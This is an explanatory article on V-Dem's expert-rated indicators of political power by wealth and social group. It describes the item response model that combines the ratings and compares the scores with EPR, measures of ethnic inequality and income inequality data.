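Outsiders can't check who rated a country. Anyone can download the individual ratings, along with estimates of each expert's reliability and some answers to a questionnaire about the experts. A reader could learn from these that one expert lowered a country's wealth rating from 2 to 1, but not which events led to the change or whether that expert had a relevant publication or a conflict of interest. As Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, notes in a conference abstract, V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the factual basis for them. Users therefore have to trust V-Dem to apply its own criteria.

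### When the ratings appear

V-Dem releases new data every spring, and has done so in March since 2020. Each release adds ratings for the previous year, so a change in January 2025 took about 14 months to appear, and a change in December 2025 took about three.

The full effect of a change late in a year can take longer to appear in the yearly scores, because V-Dem calculates each one as an average over all days of the year. If a country's score on the wealth indicator dropped by one point on 1 October 2025, and its experts entered that date, the yearly score for 2025 would be only about 0.25 lower. The full drop would first appear in the 2026 score, due in March 2027, 17 months after the event. V-Dem also publishes a file of scores by date, which would already have shown the full drop in March 2026.

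## How the ratings are combined into a score

The simplest way to turn five experts' answers into one score is to average them, and most expert surveys in political science do so. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, point out that averaging means assuming that all experts are equally reliable and understand the scale in the same way. V-Dem instead fits a separate statistical model to the ratings for each question.

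V-Dem combines the experts' ratings using a model from item response theory, a method for scoring educational tests. A pupil's mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and item response models estimate the two separately. V-Dem likewise uses its model to separate the true state of a country from the standards and mistakes of the experts who rate it.

### How an expert arrives at an answer

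Pemstein and colleagues assume that the quality V-Dem measures, such as equality of power between rich and poor, varies continuously, although experts can give only five answers. A country's true position on this scale is its latent value, z. An expert perceives z with some error, perhaps because they overlooked a study or trusted a bad source. Each expert's errors average zero and have a typical size of σ.

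The expert then compares the perception with four personal thresholds, which divide the scale into five ranges, one for each answer. The probability that the expert chooses answer k is:

Pr(y = k) = F(γₖ − zβ) − F(γₖ₋₁ − zβ)

- y is the expert's answer, and k is one of the numbers 0 to 4.
- z is the country's latent value in the year in question.
- β is the expert's reliability, and equals 1/σ. An expert with small errors has a high β.
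- γₖ is the threshold at the upper end of answer k, and γₖ₋₁ the threshold at its lower end, both divided by σ. Answer 0 has no lower limit and answer 4 no upper limit.
- F(x) is the probability that a random error, measured in units of σ, is smaller than x. V-Dem uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

Suppose β is 1, the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the country's latent value is 1. Answer 3 covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is F(1.5 − 1) − F(0.5 − 1), or 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. Although the country lies in the middle of that range, the expert has only a 38% chance of choosing answer 3. The expert has a 31% chance of choosing answer 4 and a combined 31% chance of choosing an answer below 3.

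More reliable experts choose the right category more often. In the table, the country and the thresholds on the latent scale stay the same, while the size of the expert's errors changes.

| Answer | Typical error 0.5 | Typical error 1 | Typical error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | under 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 68% | 38% | 20% |
| 4 | 16% | 31% | 40% |

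The least reliable expert is twice as likely to answer 4 as 3, because the range for answer 4 has no upper end and so includes every large upward error. A rating of 4 from this expert is therefore weak evidence that power is equal.

### Strict and lenient experts

Suppose that two experts both perceive a country at 0.6. The first switches from answer 2 to answer 3 at 0.5, and so answers 3. The second switches at 0.8, and so answers 2. They disagree only about how much equality answer 3 requires. Methodologists use the term "differential item functioning" for such differences in how people use a scale.

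If we know the experts' thresholds, we can reconcile the two answers. The first expert's perception lies between 0.5 and that expert's next threshold, say 1.5, and the second expert's lies below 0.8. Any value between 0.5 and 0.8 fits both answers. Averaging the answers to get 2.5 would hide this agreement.

V-Dem estimates the thresholds from patterns in the ratings. If one expert consistently gives lower ratings than another, but their ratings rise and fall at the same times, the first is probably stricter. If the first expert's ratings are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the second's for no apparent reason, at least one of them is probably unreliable. Bridge coders and anchoring vignettes allow similar comparisons between experts who rate different countries.

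### How much each expert counts

If the experts' perceptions were known, the estimate for a country would be a weighted average of those perceptions and a starting value. If the errors are normally distributed, each expert's perception has a weight of β² and the starting value has a weight of 1. Pemstein and colleagues give the expert's weight as β in one equation, but their description of the errors implies β².

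Suppose the starting value is 0.5, four experts perceive the country at 1, and a fifth perceives it at −1. If all five have a typical error of 1, the estimate is (0.5 + 4 − 1) / 6 = 0.58. If the fifth expert's typical error is 2, that expert's weight falls to a quarter, and the estimate is (0.5 + 4 − 0.25) / 5.25 = 0.81.

Experts who often differ from their colleagues in no consistent direction get less weight in the score. This is sensible if the colleagues are usually right, but it would also reduce the influence of an expert who notices things the others miss.

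V-Dem also assumes that no expert uses the scale upside down, by ruling out negative values of β. Marquardt and Pemstein occasionally observed experts who raised their ratings when others lowered theirs. The model gives such experts a β near zero, so their ratings hardly affect the score.

V-Dem has to estimate everything together because perceptions, thresholds and reliabilities are all unknown. A computer generates 1,800 combinations of values, and those that fit the ratings and the model's assumptions well appear more often. The country's score is the median of its 1,800 latent values, and their spread shows how uncertain the score is. Generating the combinations takes between a couple of hours and several days for each question.

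### Assumptions about thresholds

Many experts use only part of the scale. An expert on Denmark might never answer 0 or 1 on the wealth question, so the ratings would contain little information about that expert's lowest thresholds. V-Dem fills such gaps with hierarchical priors, which are assumptions about how much thresholds typically vary within and between countries.

Each expert's threshold varies around the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average varies around a world average. The assumed spread is 0.2 at both levels. Pemstein and colleagues call this number a variance in a footnote, but their program uses it as a standard deviation. With that assumed spread, the gap between two experts' thresholds has a standard deviation of about 0.28 if they rate the same country and 0.40 if they rate different ones, so the gap of 0.3 in the example above would be quite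 ordinary.

Through the country level, a few bridge coders can inform the model's estimates for many other experts. If one expert on Brazil also rates Portugal and turns out to be strict, the model moves its estimates for the other experts on Brazil somewhat toward strictness. This is reasonable if experts on a country tend to share standards, but the adjustment could mislead if the bridge coder is unusual.

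V-Dem chose 0.2 after long experimentation and discussion, and Pemstein and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Enough ratings can outweigh it. When there are few ratings, the model will underestimate how strict a strict panel is, and some of that strictness will affect the country's score.

### The starting value and countries with few links

A standard item response model would use zero, the world average, as the starting value for every country. V-Dem tried this and found that the scores of countries with few links to others moved toward that average. Experts gave several northern European countries perfect ratings on many questions for the years after the Second World War, but the model's estimates were sometimes much closer to average.

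V-Dem now takes each starting value from the ratings themselves, in two steps:

1. It averages the experts' ratings, giving more weight to ratings in which the experts expressed more confidence. If two experts answer 3 with a confidence of 80 and one answers 2 with a confidence of 40, the average is (240 + 240 + 80) / 200 = 2.8.
2. It subtracts the average for all countries and years and divides by the standard deviation. If these were 2 and 1, the starting value would be 0.8.

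The starting value has an assumed standard deviation of 1, as large as the typical difference between starting values, so the model's estimate can still end up far from it.

Pemstein and colleagues illustrate the improvement with ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. The years 2013 and 2014 were the only ones for which all experts agreed that there were none. With a starting value of zero, the estimated score for those years still fell, while the new method gave them the country's highest score.

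The new method in effect assumes that all experts share the same standards unless their ratings show otherwise. On each question, one to three countries have no expert whose ratings link them to the rest of the world. If the experts on such a country are all strict, its score will be too low, and nothing in the data can correct it.

Few countries share no experts with any other country, but weak links are common. In *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys*, Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang (2015) identified the scarcity of experts who rate several countries as a central difficulty in putting V-Dem's scores on a common scale. Marquardt and Pemstein found that in the 2016 data on political killings, the typical country shared experts with 22 others, but 11% of countries shared experts with five or fewer, and about 4% with none. Vignettes have since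 added many links, though not enough to make scores fully comparable between countries.

V-Dem also adjusts the starting value for changes in the panel. Suppose the original experts gave a country an average of 2.6 for 2005 to 2012, and later recruits gave it 2.1 for the same years. When V-Dem calculates starting values, it adds 0.5 to the recruits' ratings of that country, capping each rating at 4. It does this separately for replacements who joined before version 10 and for historians. The rest of the model uses their original ratings, so the adjustment may not remove the whole difference.

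### Years in which no rating changes

Experts often judge long periods as a whole, for example by dragging one answer across several decades. If V-Dem treated each year as a separate judgment, five experts who agreed about Sweden for 70 years would appear to have agreed independently 70 times. They would look extremely reliable, and the margin of uncertainty around Sweden's score would be far too small.

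V-Dem treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. Suppose experts rate a country from 2000 to 2025, and one lowers a rating in 2012 and another does so in 2018. The model then has three observations: 2000 to 2011, 2012 to 2017, and 2018 to 2025. Every year within a stretch receives the same score.

Pemstein and colleagues think this rule probably overstates uncertainty, because an expert who rates 70 years may have made several separate judgments, perhaps one per decade. They would rather overstate uncertainty than understate it. Coppedge and colleagues say merging also gives bridge coders more influence, which makes scores more comparable between countries.

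A side effect of this rule is that an expert's last rating can keep counting after the expert leaves. For example, if one expert stopped after 2019 and the others have not changed their ratings since 2010, the score for 2025 still includes the departed expert's last rating, as though that person had looked at the country again and seen no change. Once a remaining expert changes a rating, a new observation begins without the departed expert, so the score can move both because of the changed rating and because the panel is smaller.

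Up to version 10, a change in an expert's stated confidence also started a new observation. V-Dem dropped this rule because it made scores fluctuate with little clear benefit, especially in periods when many experts joined or left.

### Why V-Dem does not smooth scores over time

Political institutions usually change slowly, so V-Dem tried two models that pull each year's score toward the scores of neighbouring years. One assumed that each year's latent value lay near the previous year's. The other started from the year with the best links to other countries and worked outward.

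Both blurred sudden changes. All experts placed Germany in the lowest category for political killings during the Holocaust, but the country's high post-war ratings pulled the estimates for those years substantially upward. In countries with low ratings and few experts, very low scores in some years pulled down the scores for earlier years, even where experts had given higher ratings. Scores also drifted up or down during periods when no expert had changed a rating.

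V-Dem tried turning off the smoothing wherever the average rating changed by more than one category. This helped somewhat, but the cutoff was arbitrary, and turning off the smoothing weakened the links between countries. V-Dem eventually rejected smoothing altogether.

This was the right choice for anyone watching for a sudden shift of power. If several experts lower their ratings sharply in one year, high scores in earlier years don't directly raise the new score. The drawback is wider margins of uncertainty, since the model doesn't take into account that most countries change little from one year to the next.

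### The published versions of a score

V-Dem publishes each score in three forms, each with a 68% credible interval. For the wealth indicator, the names are as follows.

| Name in the dataset | What it contains | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| `v2pepwrses` | The median latent value, usually between −5 and 5 | Statistical analysis |
| `v2pepwrses_osp` | The score translated back to the scale from 0 to 4, with decimals | Description and graphs |
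| `v2pepwrses_ord` | The single answer that best fits the country, from 0 to 4 | Reading the score against the answer categories |

The endings `_codelow` and `_codehigh` mark the lower and upper ends of each interval.

For the version with decimals, V-Dem calculates the probability that a typical expert would give each answer, multiplies each answer by its probability and adds up the results. In the first example above, with a latent value of 1, this gives about 2.9, while the whole-number version gives 3.

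The version with decimals is easy to read but distorts distances. With the same thresholds, raising the latent value from 1 to 2 increases the translated score by about 0.7, from 2.9 to 3.6. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 0.3, because the scale ends at 4. So a fall in equality in a very equal country looks smaller than an equally large fall in a country near the middle of the scale. Coppedge and colleagues advise anyone who uses this version in a statistical analysis to confirm the results with the latent values.

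### Judging whether two scores differ

Suppose a country's score on the wealth indicator falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and each score has a 68% interval of 0.3 on either side. The first interval runs from 0.5 to 1.1 and the second from 0.1 to 0.7. Pemstein and colleagues' rule of thumb is that we can be reasonably confident something changed if two 68% intervals don't overlap. These two overlap, so by this rule we can't be reasonably confident that anything changed.

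Waiting for the intervals to separate is a fairly strict rule, and it would miss many changes that are probably real. If the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the difference of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.42, and the probability that the latent value really fell is about 83%. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 0.6, at which point the probability of a real fall is about 92%.

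Pemstein and colleagues recommend directly using the 1,800 simulated values, which V-Dem publishes in an online archive. For each simulation, a user subtracts the earlier year's value from the later year's. If the result is negative in 1,490 of the 1,800 cases, the probability of a fall is 83%. This method also accounts for errors that the two scores share. For example, an error in estimating how strict the experts are shifts both years' scores in the same direction, so the subtraction largely cancels it out.

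Comparing two countries is harder because mostly different experts rate each one, so uncertainty about the experts' relative strictness doesn't cancel out. Where there are few links between the countries, the result also depends heavily on V-Dem's assumption that experts' standards don't differ very much.

### Tests against simple averages

Nobody knows the true latent values of real countries, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested the method on artificial data. They began with V-Dem's question on political killings, which 1,171 experts had answered for 174 countries. They took the standardised average ratings as the truth and kept the real pattern of who had rated which country and year. They then simulated new ratings from experts with known thresholds and reliability.

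The simulations combined three levels of reliability with seven patterns of thresholds, giving 21 settings, each simulated three times. At the worst level of reliability, about 18% of the simulated experts tended to give higher ratings when the true value was lower. In the worst settings for thresholds, some experts' standards were far stricter or more lenient than the normal range.

When all experts were equally reliable and used the same thresholds, a model that allowed thresholds and reliability to vary by expert was about as accurate as a simple average. When reliability varied greatly, the model was generally much more accurate. Its main weakness was in handling experts who were extremely strict or lenient across the whole scale. A simpler model, which shifted all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount, did better in that case, though Marquardt and Pemstein consider such extreme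 differences unlikely.

They also varied how much countries were linked by experts who rated more than one. When experts rated every year for all the countries they knew, every method became more accurate and the choice of method often mattered less. When each expert rated only one country, the item response models were still more accurate than simple averages, but they had substantial errors if experts' thresholds differed greatly.

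These results favour the model, but the test was easier than combining real ratings. The simulation generated ratings with the same kind of equation that the model uses, and gave each expert independent random errors. It included no cases where all the experts on a country overlooked the same thing, an error that Marquardt and Pemstein concede is hard to correct afterwards.

Unlike V-Dem's current model, the tested version gave every country a starting value of zero and used no vignettes, so the current model may do better where links are weak. Experts may also make larger errors on the wealth question than on political killings, because private influence over policy leaves less evidence.

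With the real ratings of political killings, the choice of method made a moderate difference. Simple averages correlated at 0.89 to 0.99 with the results of the six item response models that Marquardt and Pemstein tried. The order of countries and years changed more, with rank correlations as low as 0.72. The averages also had much wider margins of uncertainty. For Russia, where experts disagreed in every year, the margins were so wide that it was hard to tell whether anything had changed.

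Pemstein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin showing that averaging experts' ratings can mislead researchers who use the averages in further analysis. A 2019 study of V-Dem's experts by Marquardt and three co-authors found that experts who were attentive, confident and knowledgeable about the context tended to have higher estimated reliability. This is some evidence that the model's weights reflect the quality of an expert's work and not just chance.

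### Weaknesses that V-Dem acknowledges

The model corrects for experts who are strict or lenient, but it largely assumes that they make no other systematic errors. A narrow interval therefore shows that experts agree and seem reliable, but they may still all be mistaken.

The model also gives each expert a single set of thresholds for each question, which applies to every country and year. Pemstein and colleagues note that an expert might judge different countries by different standards. A Brazilian expert who expects more of Brazil than of Portugal would give a false impression of how the two compare, and V-Dem relies on bridge coders for such comparisons. Similarly, if experts gradually came to demand more equality before answering 3, scores would fall even if the distribution of power hadn't changed.

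Each expert's reliability is also constant over time, so an expert who knows the 1990s thoroughly and the 1920s only from textbooks has the same β for both decades. Marquardt and Pemstein suggest that experts' own statements of confidence could help correct this. V-Dem currently uses those statements only to calculate the starting value.

Some compromises are more technical. V-Dem counts some regular experts' ratings twice, once in the country's score and again when it learns from lateral ratings, which cover several countries on a single date, by comparing them with the regular ratings for that date. It also doesn't fully account for errors that persist. An expert who is too optimistic about a country before a coup may remain so afterwards, but the model treats the errors in the two periods as unrelated.

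The number of experts also affects how stable a score is. The score moves more if one of four experts changes a rating than if one of six does, and panels shrink at different rates in different countries. Pemstein and colleagues advise that indices built from several indicators are less sensitive to one expert changing a rating. But anyone studying how power is divided between rich and poor has to rely on a single indicator.

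V-Dem is considering asking experts which of two cases ranks higher, instead of having them choose a category for each. This is easier, and experts may be able to compare countries they don't know well enough to rate. It could also reveal finer differences than five categories allow.

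## Comparison with other data on groups and equality

V-Dem's model can't detect a mistake that all the experts on a country share, but data collected independently and in a different way might reveal it. Agreement between separate measures of the same thing is called convergent validity. The social group indicator is easier to check this way than the wealth indicator, because researchers who study civil war have long recorded which ethnic groups hold government office.

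### How Ethnic Power Relations measures inclusion

The most prominent of these records is Ethnic Power Relations (EPR). Specialists on each region list a country's politically relevant ethnic groups and decide whether each one is included in power. If they disagree, EPR consults more specialists. The dataset also gives each group's share of the population.

A group counts as included if one of its members holds an executive post, such as president, prime minister or cabinet minister. Marquardt adds up the population shares of the included groups to give each country a yearly score between 0 and 1. Countries where EPR codes ethnicity as irrelevant to power receive a 1.

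Suppose a country has three groups, with 55%, 30% and 15% of the population, and all ministers come from the largest. The country's score is 0.55. If the president appoints one minister from the second group, the score rises to 0.85, the same as if that group took half the cabinet. If the minister resigns and no one from that group replaces them, the score returns to 0.55.

Because the score is a share of the population, 0.55 means the same thing in every country, unlike a rating by experts with different standards. But the score depends on assuming that all members of a group share its status. EPR also lists only groups that already matter in politics, so it could miss a group that has been too weak to organise.

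### Where the two datasets agree and disagree

Marquardt compared the EPR scores with V-Dem's social group indicator for 1946 to 2017 and found a strong correlation. In Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa and the United States, the general trends were similar. The EPR scores tended to stay flat for years and then jump when the makeup of the executive changed, most noticeably in Brazil, while V-Dem's scores changed more gradually.

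Vaccaro found a compatible result using a broader V-Dem measure, the index of exclusion by social group, which includes the social group indicator. Of the measures of ethnic dominance and exclusion he compared, this index and EPR's measure of exclusion were the most alike.

There are also many large disagreements. In the following countries, EPR found high inclusion and V-Dem's experts found low inclusion.

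| Country | Years | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1949–2017 | Nearly everyone has the same ethnicity, but V-Dem's experts treat the exclusion of the whole population as exclusion |
| Oman and Qatar | 1972–2017 | EPR leaves out non-citizens, and V-Dem's experts probably count them |
| Somalia | 1971–1992 and 2013 | V-Dem's experts can count clans and tribes that EPR does not treat as relevant ethnic groups |
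| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | 1969–2017 | EPR treats the country as having one ethnic group, and V-Dem's experts may see several |
| China | Much of 1946–2017 | The Han majority is included, but minorities have little representation in national politics |

Most of these disagreements are about what to measure, and neither dataset is right in all of them. For Somalia, V-Dem's scores are more useful, because a measure that ignores clans misses the main division in the country's politics. For North Korea, the EPR score fits the wording of V-Dem's question better than V-Dem's score does.

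China shows how much the severity of exclusion matters. Han Chinese make up more than 90% of the population, so a measure based on population shares will give China a high score however the state treats everyone else. V-Dem's experts can give it a low rating because the excluded minorities have so little power. The two measures will differ in the same way wherever a small minority faces extreme discrimination.

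### The United States from the 1940s to 2025

The United States is relatively inclusive in the EPR data from 1946 onward, because white Americans were a large majority and held executive office. V-Dem's score starts very low in the 1940s, rises gradually to a fairly high level, and declines somewhat in the last years before 2017. V-Dem's series is much more believable for the early decades, when southern states prevented most of their Black citizens from voting.

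The two datasets also differ on Barack Obama's election as president in 2008. Under EPR's rules, the election brought African Americans into power, and the US score in EPR rose markedly. V-Dem's score shows no large shift.

EPR's coders can't have applied the one-appointment rule literally here. Robert Weaver became the first Black cabinet secretary in 1966, and several others followed before 2008. If one appointment were always enough, African Americans would have counted as included four decades earlier. The coders evidently used some judgment about which appointments gave a group real power, so the coding is less mechanical than Marquardt's summary suggests.

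V-Dem's experts had little room to record a change after Obama's election. Answer 3, under which all groups have some power and some have more, fits the United States in both 2007 and 2010. An expert who thought that Black Americans had gained considerable influence could still have chosen 3 for both years. A small shift seems reasonable, since the election did not transform Congress, state governments or the courts, but it does not show that the experts considered the change symbolic.

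Sigman and Lindberg track two indices built from V-Dem's indicators over time in the United States. The equal access index rose in the 1920s and 1930s, after women gained the vote, and again in the late 1960s, after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The social group indicator probably contributed to the later rise. The equal protection index rose most steeply around the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although Sigman and Lindberg note that protection in practice came more slowly in the South. Experts may therefore have dated a gradual change to the year of a famous law. If they generally do this, V-Dem's scores will move too early when a change begins with legislation, and perhaps too late when it happens without a new law.

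In 2025, V-Dem's liberal democracy index for the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest one-year drop since the series began in 1789. V-Dem reports that the largest falls were in indicators of constraints on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. Indicators of voting rights and freedom of association changed far less or not at all. V-Dem doesn't mention the social group indicator in its statement on the drop, but how that indicator moved in 2025 matters for the broader question of what it measures.

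### General freedom or the power of groups

In Marquardt's regressions, the social group indicator was the strongest predictor of the EPR score. However, the indicator was more closely associated with V-Dem's indices of civil liberties and electoral democracy than with the EPR score.

Marquardt's list of the largest disagreements gives some evidence that experts partly rate how free a country is. The list includes Venezuela until 1958, Haiti until 1990 and Tunisia until 2011, all with high EPR scores and low V-Dem scores. These disagreements ended when Venezuela's and Tunisia's dictators fell and Haiti held its first free presidential election, probably because V-Dem's scores rose even though the countries' ethnic make-up had not changed.

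The list is also lopsided. In the years Marquardt lists, by count, EPR was high and V-Dem low in 407 cases, most of them under authoritarian governments. The reverse was true in only 54 cases, including Brazil after military rule and Sierra Leone after its civil war. This imbalance may arise partly because so many countries have a perfect EPR score. The link with type of government also has exceptions, such as Bhutan, which has high V-Dem scores and low EPR scores from 2001 but held its first general election only in 2008.

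The other explanation, that freedom and equality between groups really go together, is also plausible, since dictators often rely on people from their own region, clan or religion. In Tunisia, both presidents before 2011 came from the same stretch of coast, and people in the interior had long complained of neglect. V-Dem's definition of a social group includes region, so experts who raised Tunisia's rating after 2011 may have been rating equality between groups, as V-Dem asked.

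The regressions offer some support for this view. Among countries with similar levels of civil liberties and electoral democracy, the social group indicator tended to be higher where the EPR score was higher. It also tended to be higher in countries with many small groups and lower in those divided into two large blocs. These factors should matter little if experts were rating freedom alone. The EPR score had the opposite relationship with diversity, perhaps because a country with many groups can't include all of them in the executive.

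Shared errors would also make the indicator follow V-Dem's other indices closely. V-Dem's experts supply most of the information for all of them, so if those who know a country are generally too optimistic about it, all its scores will be too high. Different people compiled the EPR data, so these errors don't affect it. The EPR score also stays flat and then jumps, so a measure that changes gradually cannot follow it very closely.

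Sigman and Lindberg report that the equal access index correlates at 0.74 with V-Dem's electoral index, but only at about 0.6 with the civil liberties and political rights ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation. This gap could mean that V-Dem's scores share errors, but it is weak evidence because the correlations cover different years.

Countries where freedom and group power moved in opposite directions would provide a more informative test. Bolivia under Evo Morales, president from 2006 to 2019, is a promising case. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes greater representation for indigenous communities in those years, but also a centralisation of power and a disregard for constitutional norms that ended in the breakdown of democracy. Bolivia's score over this period should therefore have risen in expert ratings of group power and fallen in expert ratings of general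 freedom.

The United States in 2025 could serve as a second test, because checks on the executive weakened far more than voting rights did. If the social group score fell as steeply as the liberal democracy index, experts would need to name particular groups that lost power that year. Otherwise, their ratings would look like a judgment on the government as a whole.

General freedom probably accounts for part of the social group score, given the evidence from uniform dictatorships, but the results on diversity make it unlikely to account for all of it. A fall in the score could therefore reflect a loss of civil liberties rather than one group gaining power over another. Checking whether civil liberties fell in the same year would help distinguish the two.

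### Marquardt's combined model

EPR scores are easier to compare between countries, and V-Dem's show finer changes within them, so Marquardt tried to combine the two. His simpler model treats EPR as one more expert who rated every country. It sorts the EPR score into eight categories, each covering an eighth of the population, and estimates EPR's thresholds and reliability as it would for a human expert.

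In principle, this should help with weak links between countries. If a panel's ratings rise and fall with the EPR score but are always lower than expected from that score, the model can estimate how strict the panel is and correct for it.

The EPR data had little influence on the combined scores. The model estimated their reliability at 0.57, against an average of 1.15 for V-Dem's experts. If influence depends on the square of reliability, EPR counts about a quarter as much as one typical expert, and most countries have five or more experts. The combined scores therefore stayed close to V-Dem's, with exceptions such as Kazakhstan, whose low EPR score pulled its combined score down. The EPR data mainly helped distinguish between countries with low inclusion. At the top of the scale, they could hardly separate a country that includes everyone from one that badly mistreats a small minority.

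A larger model adds three kinds of information:

- V-Dem's ratings of whether social groups have equal civil liberties, from 1,145 experts.
- EPR's record of which groups the state actively discriminates against.
- The size and number of a country's ethnic and religious groups, and the share of its people who belong to politically relevant groups.

Data on diversity determine each country's starting value. More diverse countries start lower, and the ratings can then move them up. As a result, the larger model generally gave countries such as Brazil and India lower scores than the simpler one did. It gave China a higher score because the Han majority is so large. China's score also shows a recent decline, which Marquardt attributes to the treatment of the Uighurs.

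Marquardt then tested how well all the measures predict the outbreak of civil conflict. Many scholars believe that excluding groups makes conflict more likely, so higher scores on a good measure of inclusion should predict less conflict. The table shows how the yearly probability of an outbreak changes, in percentage points, from the least to the most inclusive countries. The estimates control for electoral democracy, income per person and population.

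| Measure | All differences | All differences, with controls | Changes within countries | Changes within countries, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | −3 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Social group indicator | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Simpler combined model | −2 | −1 | −1 | +4 |
| Larger combined model | −7 | −10 | −8 | −5 |

Only the larger model's results remained statistically significant with controls, and the last of them was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Marquardt considers this strong evidence that the larger model measures inclusion best.

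The problem with this conclusion is that the larger model uses ethnic and religious diversity to calculate its scores, but diversity is not among the controls. If diverse countries have more civil conflict for other reasons, such as disputes over language or territory, the larger model would predict conflict better even if it measured inclusion no better. A fairer test would control for diversity in every column.

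The social group indicator did about as well as the EPR score in this test, so the results give little reason to prefer one over the other. Both are only weakly related to conflict, which also leaves little reason for confidence in either. This may be because the measures are poor or because exclusion affects conflict less than the theory implies.

### Six measures of ethnic inequality

*Measuring Ethnic Inequality* (Leipziger 2022) compared six measures of social and economic inequality between ethnic groups. One is V-Dem's question about whether social groups have equal access to public services such as schools, clean water and health care, which is separate from the social group indicator. The comparison therefore tests whether experts can judge inequality between groups without a list of groups, but it doesn't directly test their ratings of political power.

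The other five measures use satellites, economic statistics and household surveys.

| What the measure compares | Countries | Correlation with V-Dem's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time light per person in the home regions of ethnic groups | 173 | 0.55 |
| Economic output in the poorest group's home region and in the whole country | 163 | 0.05 |
| Household wealth of ethnic groups, from surveys | 75 | 0.31 |
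| Income of ethnic groups, from surveys | 46 | 0.64 |
| Education of ethnic groups, from surveys | 86 | 0.17 |

Leipziger was surprised by how little the six measures agreed. Of the fourteen correlations he could calculate, only three were about 0.4 or higher, whereas competing measures of democracy usually correlate at 0.8 or more. V-Dem's measure had the highest average correlation with the others, at 0.34. But its correlation of 0.17 with the education measure is disappointing, because schooling is one of the services that V-Dem's experts are supposed to consider.

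A low correlation can also result from limitations of the other measure. Satellites can't distinguish the incomes of groups that live side by side, such as Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. The measure based on night-time light also places South Africa close to the world average for ethnic inequality, which is hard to believe. The measure of economic output compares only the poorest group with the national average, so it should differ from measures that cover all groups.

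Leipziger also repeated four published studies, replacing the original measure of ethnic inequality with each of the others. With V-Dem's measure, greater inequality was associated with lower income per person, a higher risk of democratic breakdown and fewer public goods, as three of the studies had found. The fourth study had linked ethnic inequality to civil war, but with V-Dem's measure there was almost no relationship.

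Leipziger judges V-Dem's measure and the one based on night-time light to be the best for comparing inequality across all groups in many countries. He mainly criticizes V-Dem because nobody can check which groups the experts had in mind or how much they knew about a particular year. He recommends that researchers publish scores for each group, which V-Dem can't do because it doesn't ask its experts for them.

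The data on Qatar again disagree. V-Dem's experts rate access to services there as highly unequal, while ethnic inequality is zero on the measure based on night-time light. Leipziger suspects that the experts are counting non-citizens, which would be reasonable here because the survey on exclusion, unlike the one on political equality, includes migration status. Yet the ratings of Qatar look similar in both surveys, so experts may think of the same main divisions in a country whichever question they are answering.

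### Tests of the egalitarian indices

Sigman and Lindberg ran a wider set of tests, mostly on the indices, when they introduced V-Dem's measures of egalitarian democracy. Only two sets of results cover the wealth and social group indicators separately. One shows how closely each indicator correlates with the indices, which is partly circular because the indices are calculated partly from these indicators. The other shows how much experts agree with one another.

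The reported measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if experts always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Equality of health | 0.55 |
| Equality of education | 0.54 |
| Power distributed by gender | 0.47 |
| Power distributed by social group | 0.45 |
| Power distributed by socioeconomic position | 0.42 |
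| Universal or means-tested welfare | 0.31 |

Sigman and Lindberg concede that these levels of agreement are not high and could be cause for concern. Experts agree most about health and education, where they can see results such as clinics and schools. The figures are based on the experts' original answers, before V-Dem's model corrects for some experts rating more strictly than others, so the experts probably agree more about the underlying situation than the figures indicate.

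Kappa, a related statistic, counts only identical answers as agreement in its simplest form. It is higher for the social group question (0.22) than for the wealth question (0.16). A weighted version, which gives partial credit for answers that are close together, raises the wealth figure and lowers the social group figure, both to 0.19. So experts match exactly more often on social groups, but when they differ, they seem to differ by more. One would expect this if some experts on a country were thinking of religion and others of language or region.

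Sigman and Lindberg's comparisons with outside data use only the indices. The equal access index correlates at 0.66 with average years of schooling, −0.52 with infant mortality and 0.44 with a measure of workers' rights. All three correlations have the expected sign, but none of the outside measures is about political power. Sigman and Lindberg knew of no other measure of egalitarian democracy to use instead.

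Even a very high correlation would not show that each part of the index is accurate. The equal access index, which includes power by gender, correlates more strongly with V-Dem's index of women's empowerment (0.83) than with any of the outside measures. An error in the wealth indicator could therefore go unnoticed if the other two indicators were accurate.

Experts' personal characteristics generally had small effects on their ratings, though this was tested only for the indices. On the questions about access to power, experts who worked for the government gave somewhat lower ratings than others, and believers in the free market gave slightly higher ones. But an expert's view of markets seems more likely to influence ratings of how much power the rich have than ratings of how much power men have, and pooling the three questions would hide such a difference.

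## The wealth indicator compared with income inequality and known cases

No dataset records the power of rich people the way EPR records the ethnicity of ministers, so researchers have to check the wealth indicator less directly. If money helps people gain political power, the score should usually be lower where incomes are more unequal. It should also fall in countries where the rich clearly gained influence.

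### Income inequality in 136 countries

In *Poor and powerless*, the sociologist Wade Cole compared the wealth indicator with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all the income. The data cover up to 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, with 2,640 observations, each for one country in one year.

Cole used a regression to compare countries that differed in income inequality but were similar in income per person, democracy, workers' rights, trade, foreign investment and several other characteristics. Each additional Gini point was associated with a wealth score 0.023 standard deviations lower. A second estimate, which used instrumental variables to isolate the effect of inequality, was twice as large.

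| Method | One more Gini point | Ten more Gini points | 95% range for ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.023 | −0.23 | −0.37 to −0.09 |
| Instrumental variables | −0.046 | −0.46 | −0.79 to −0.13 |

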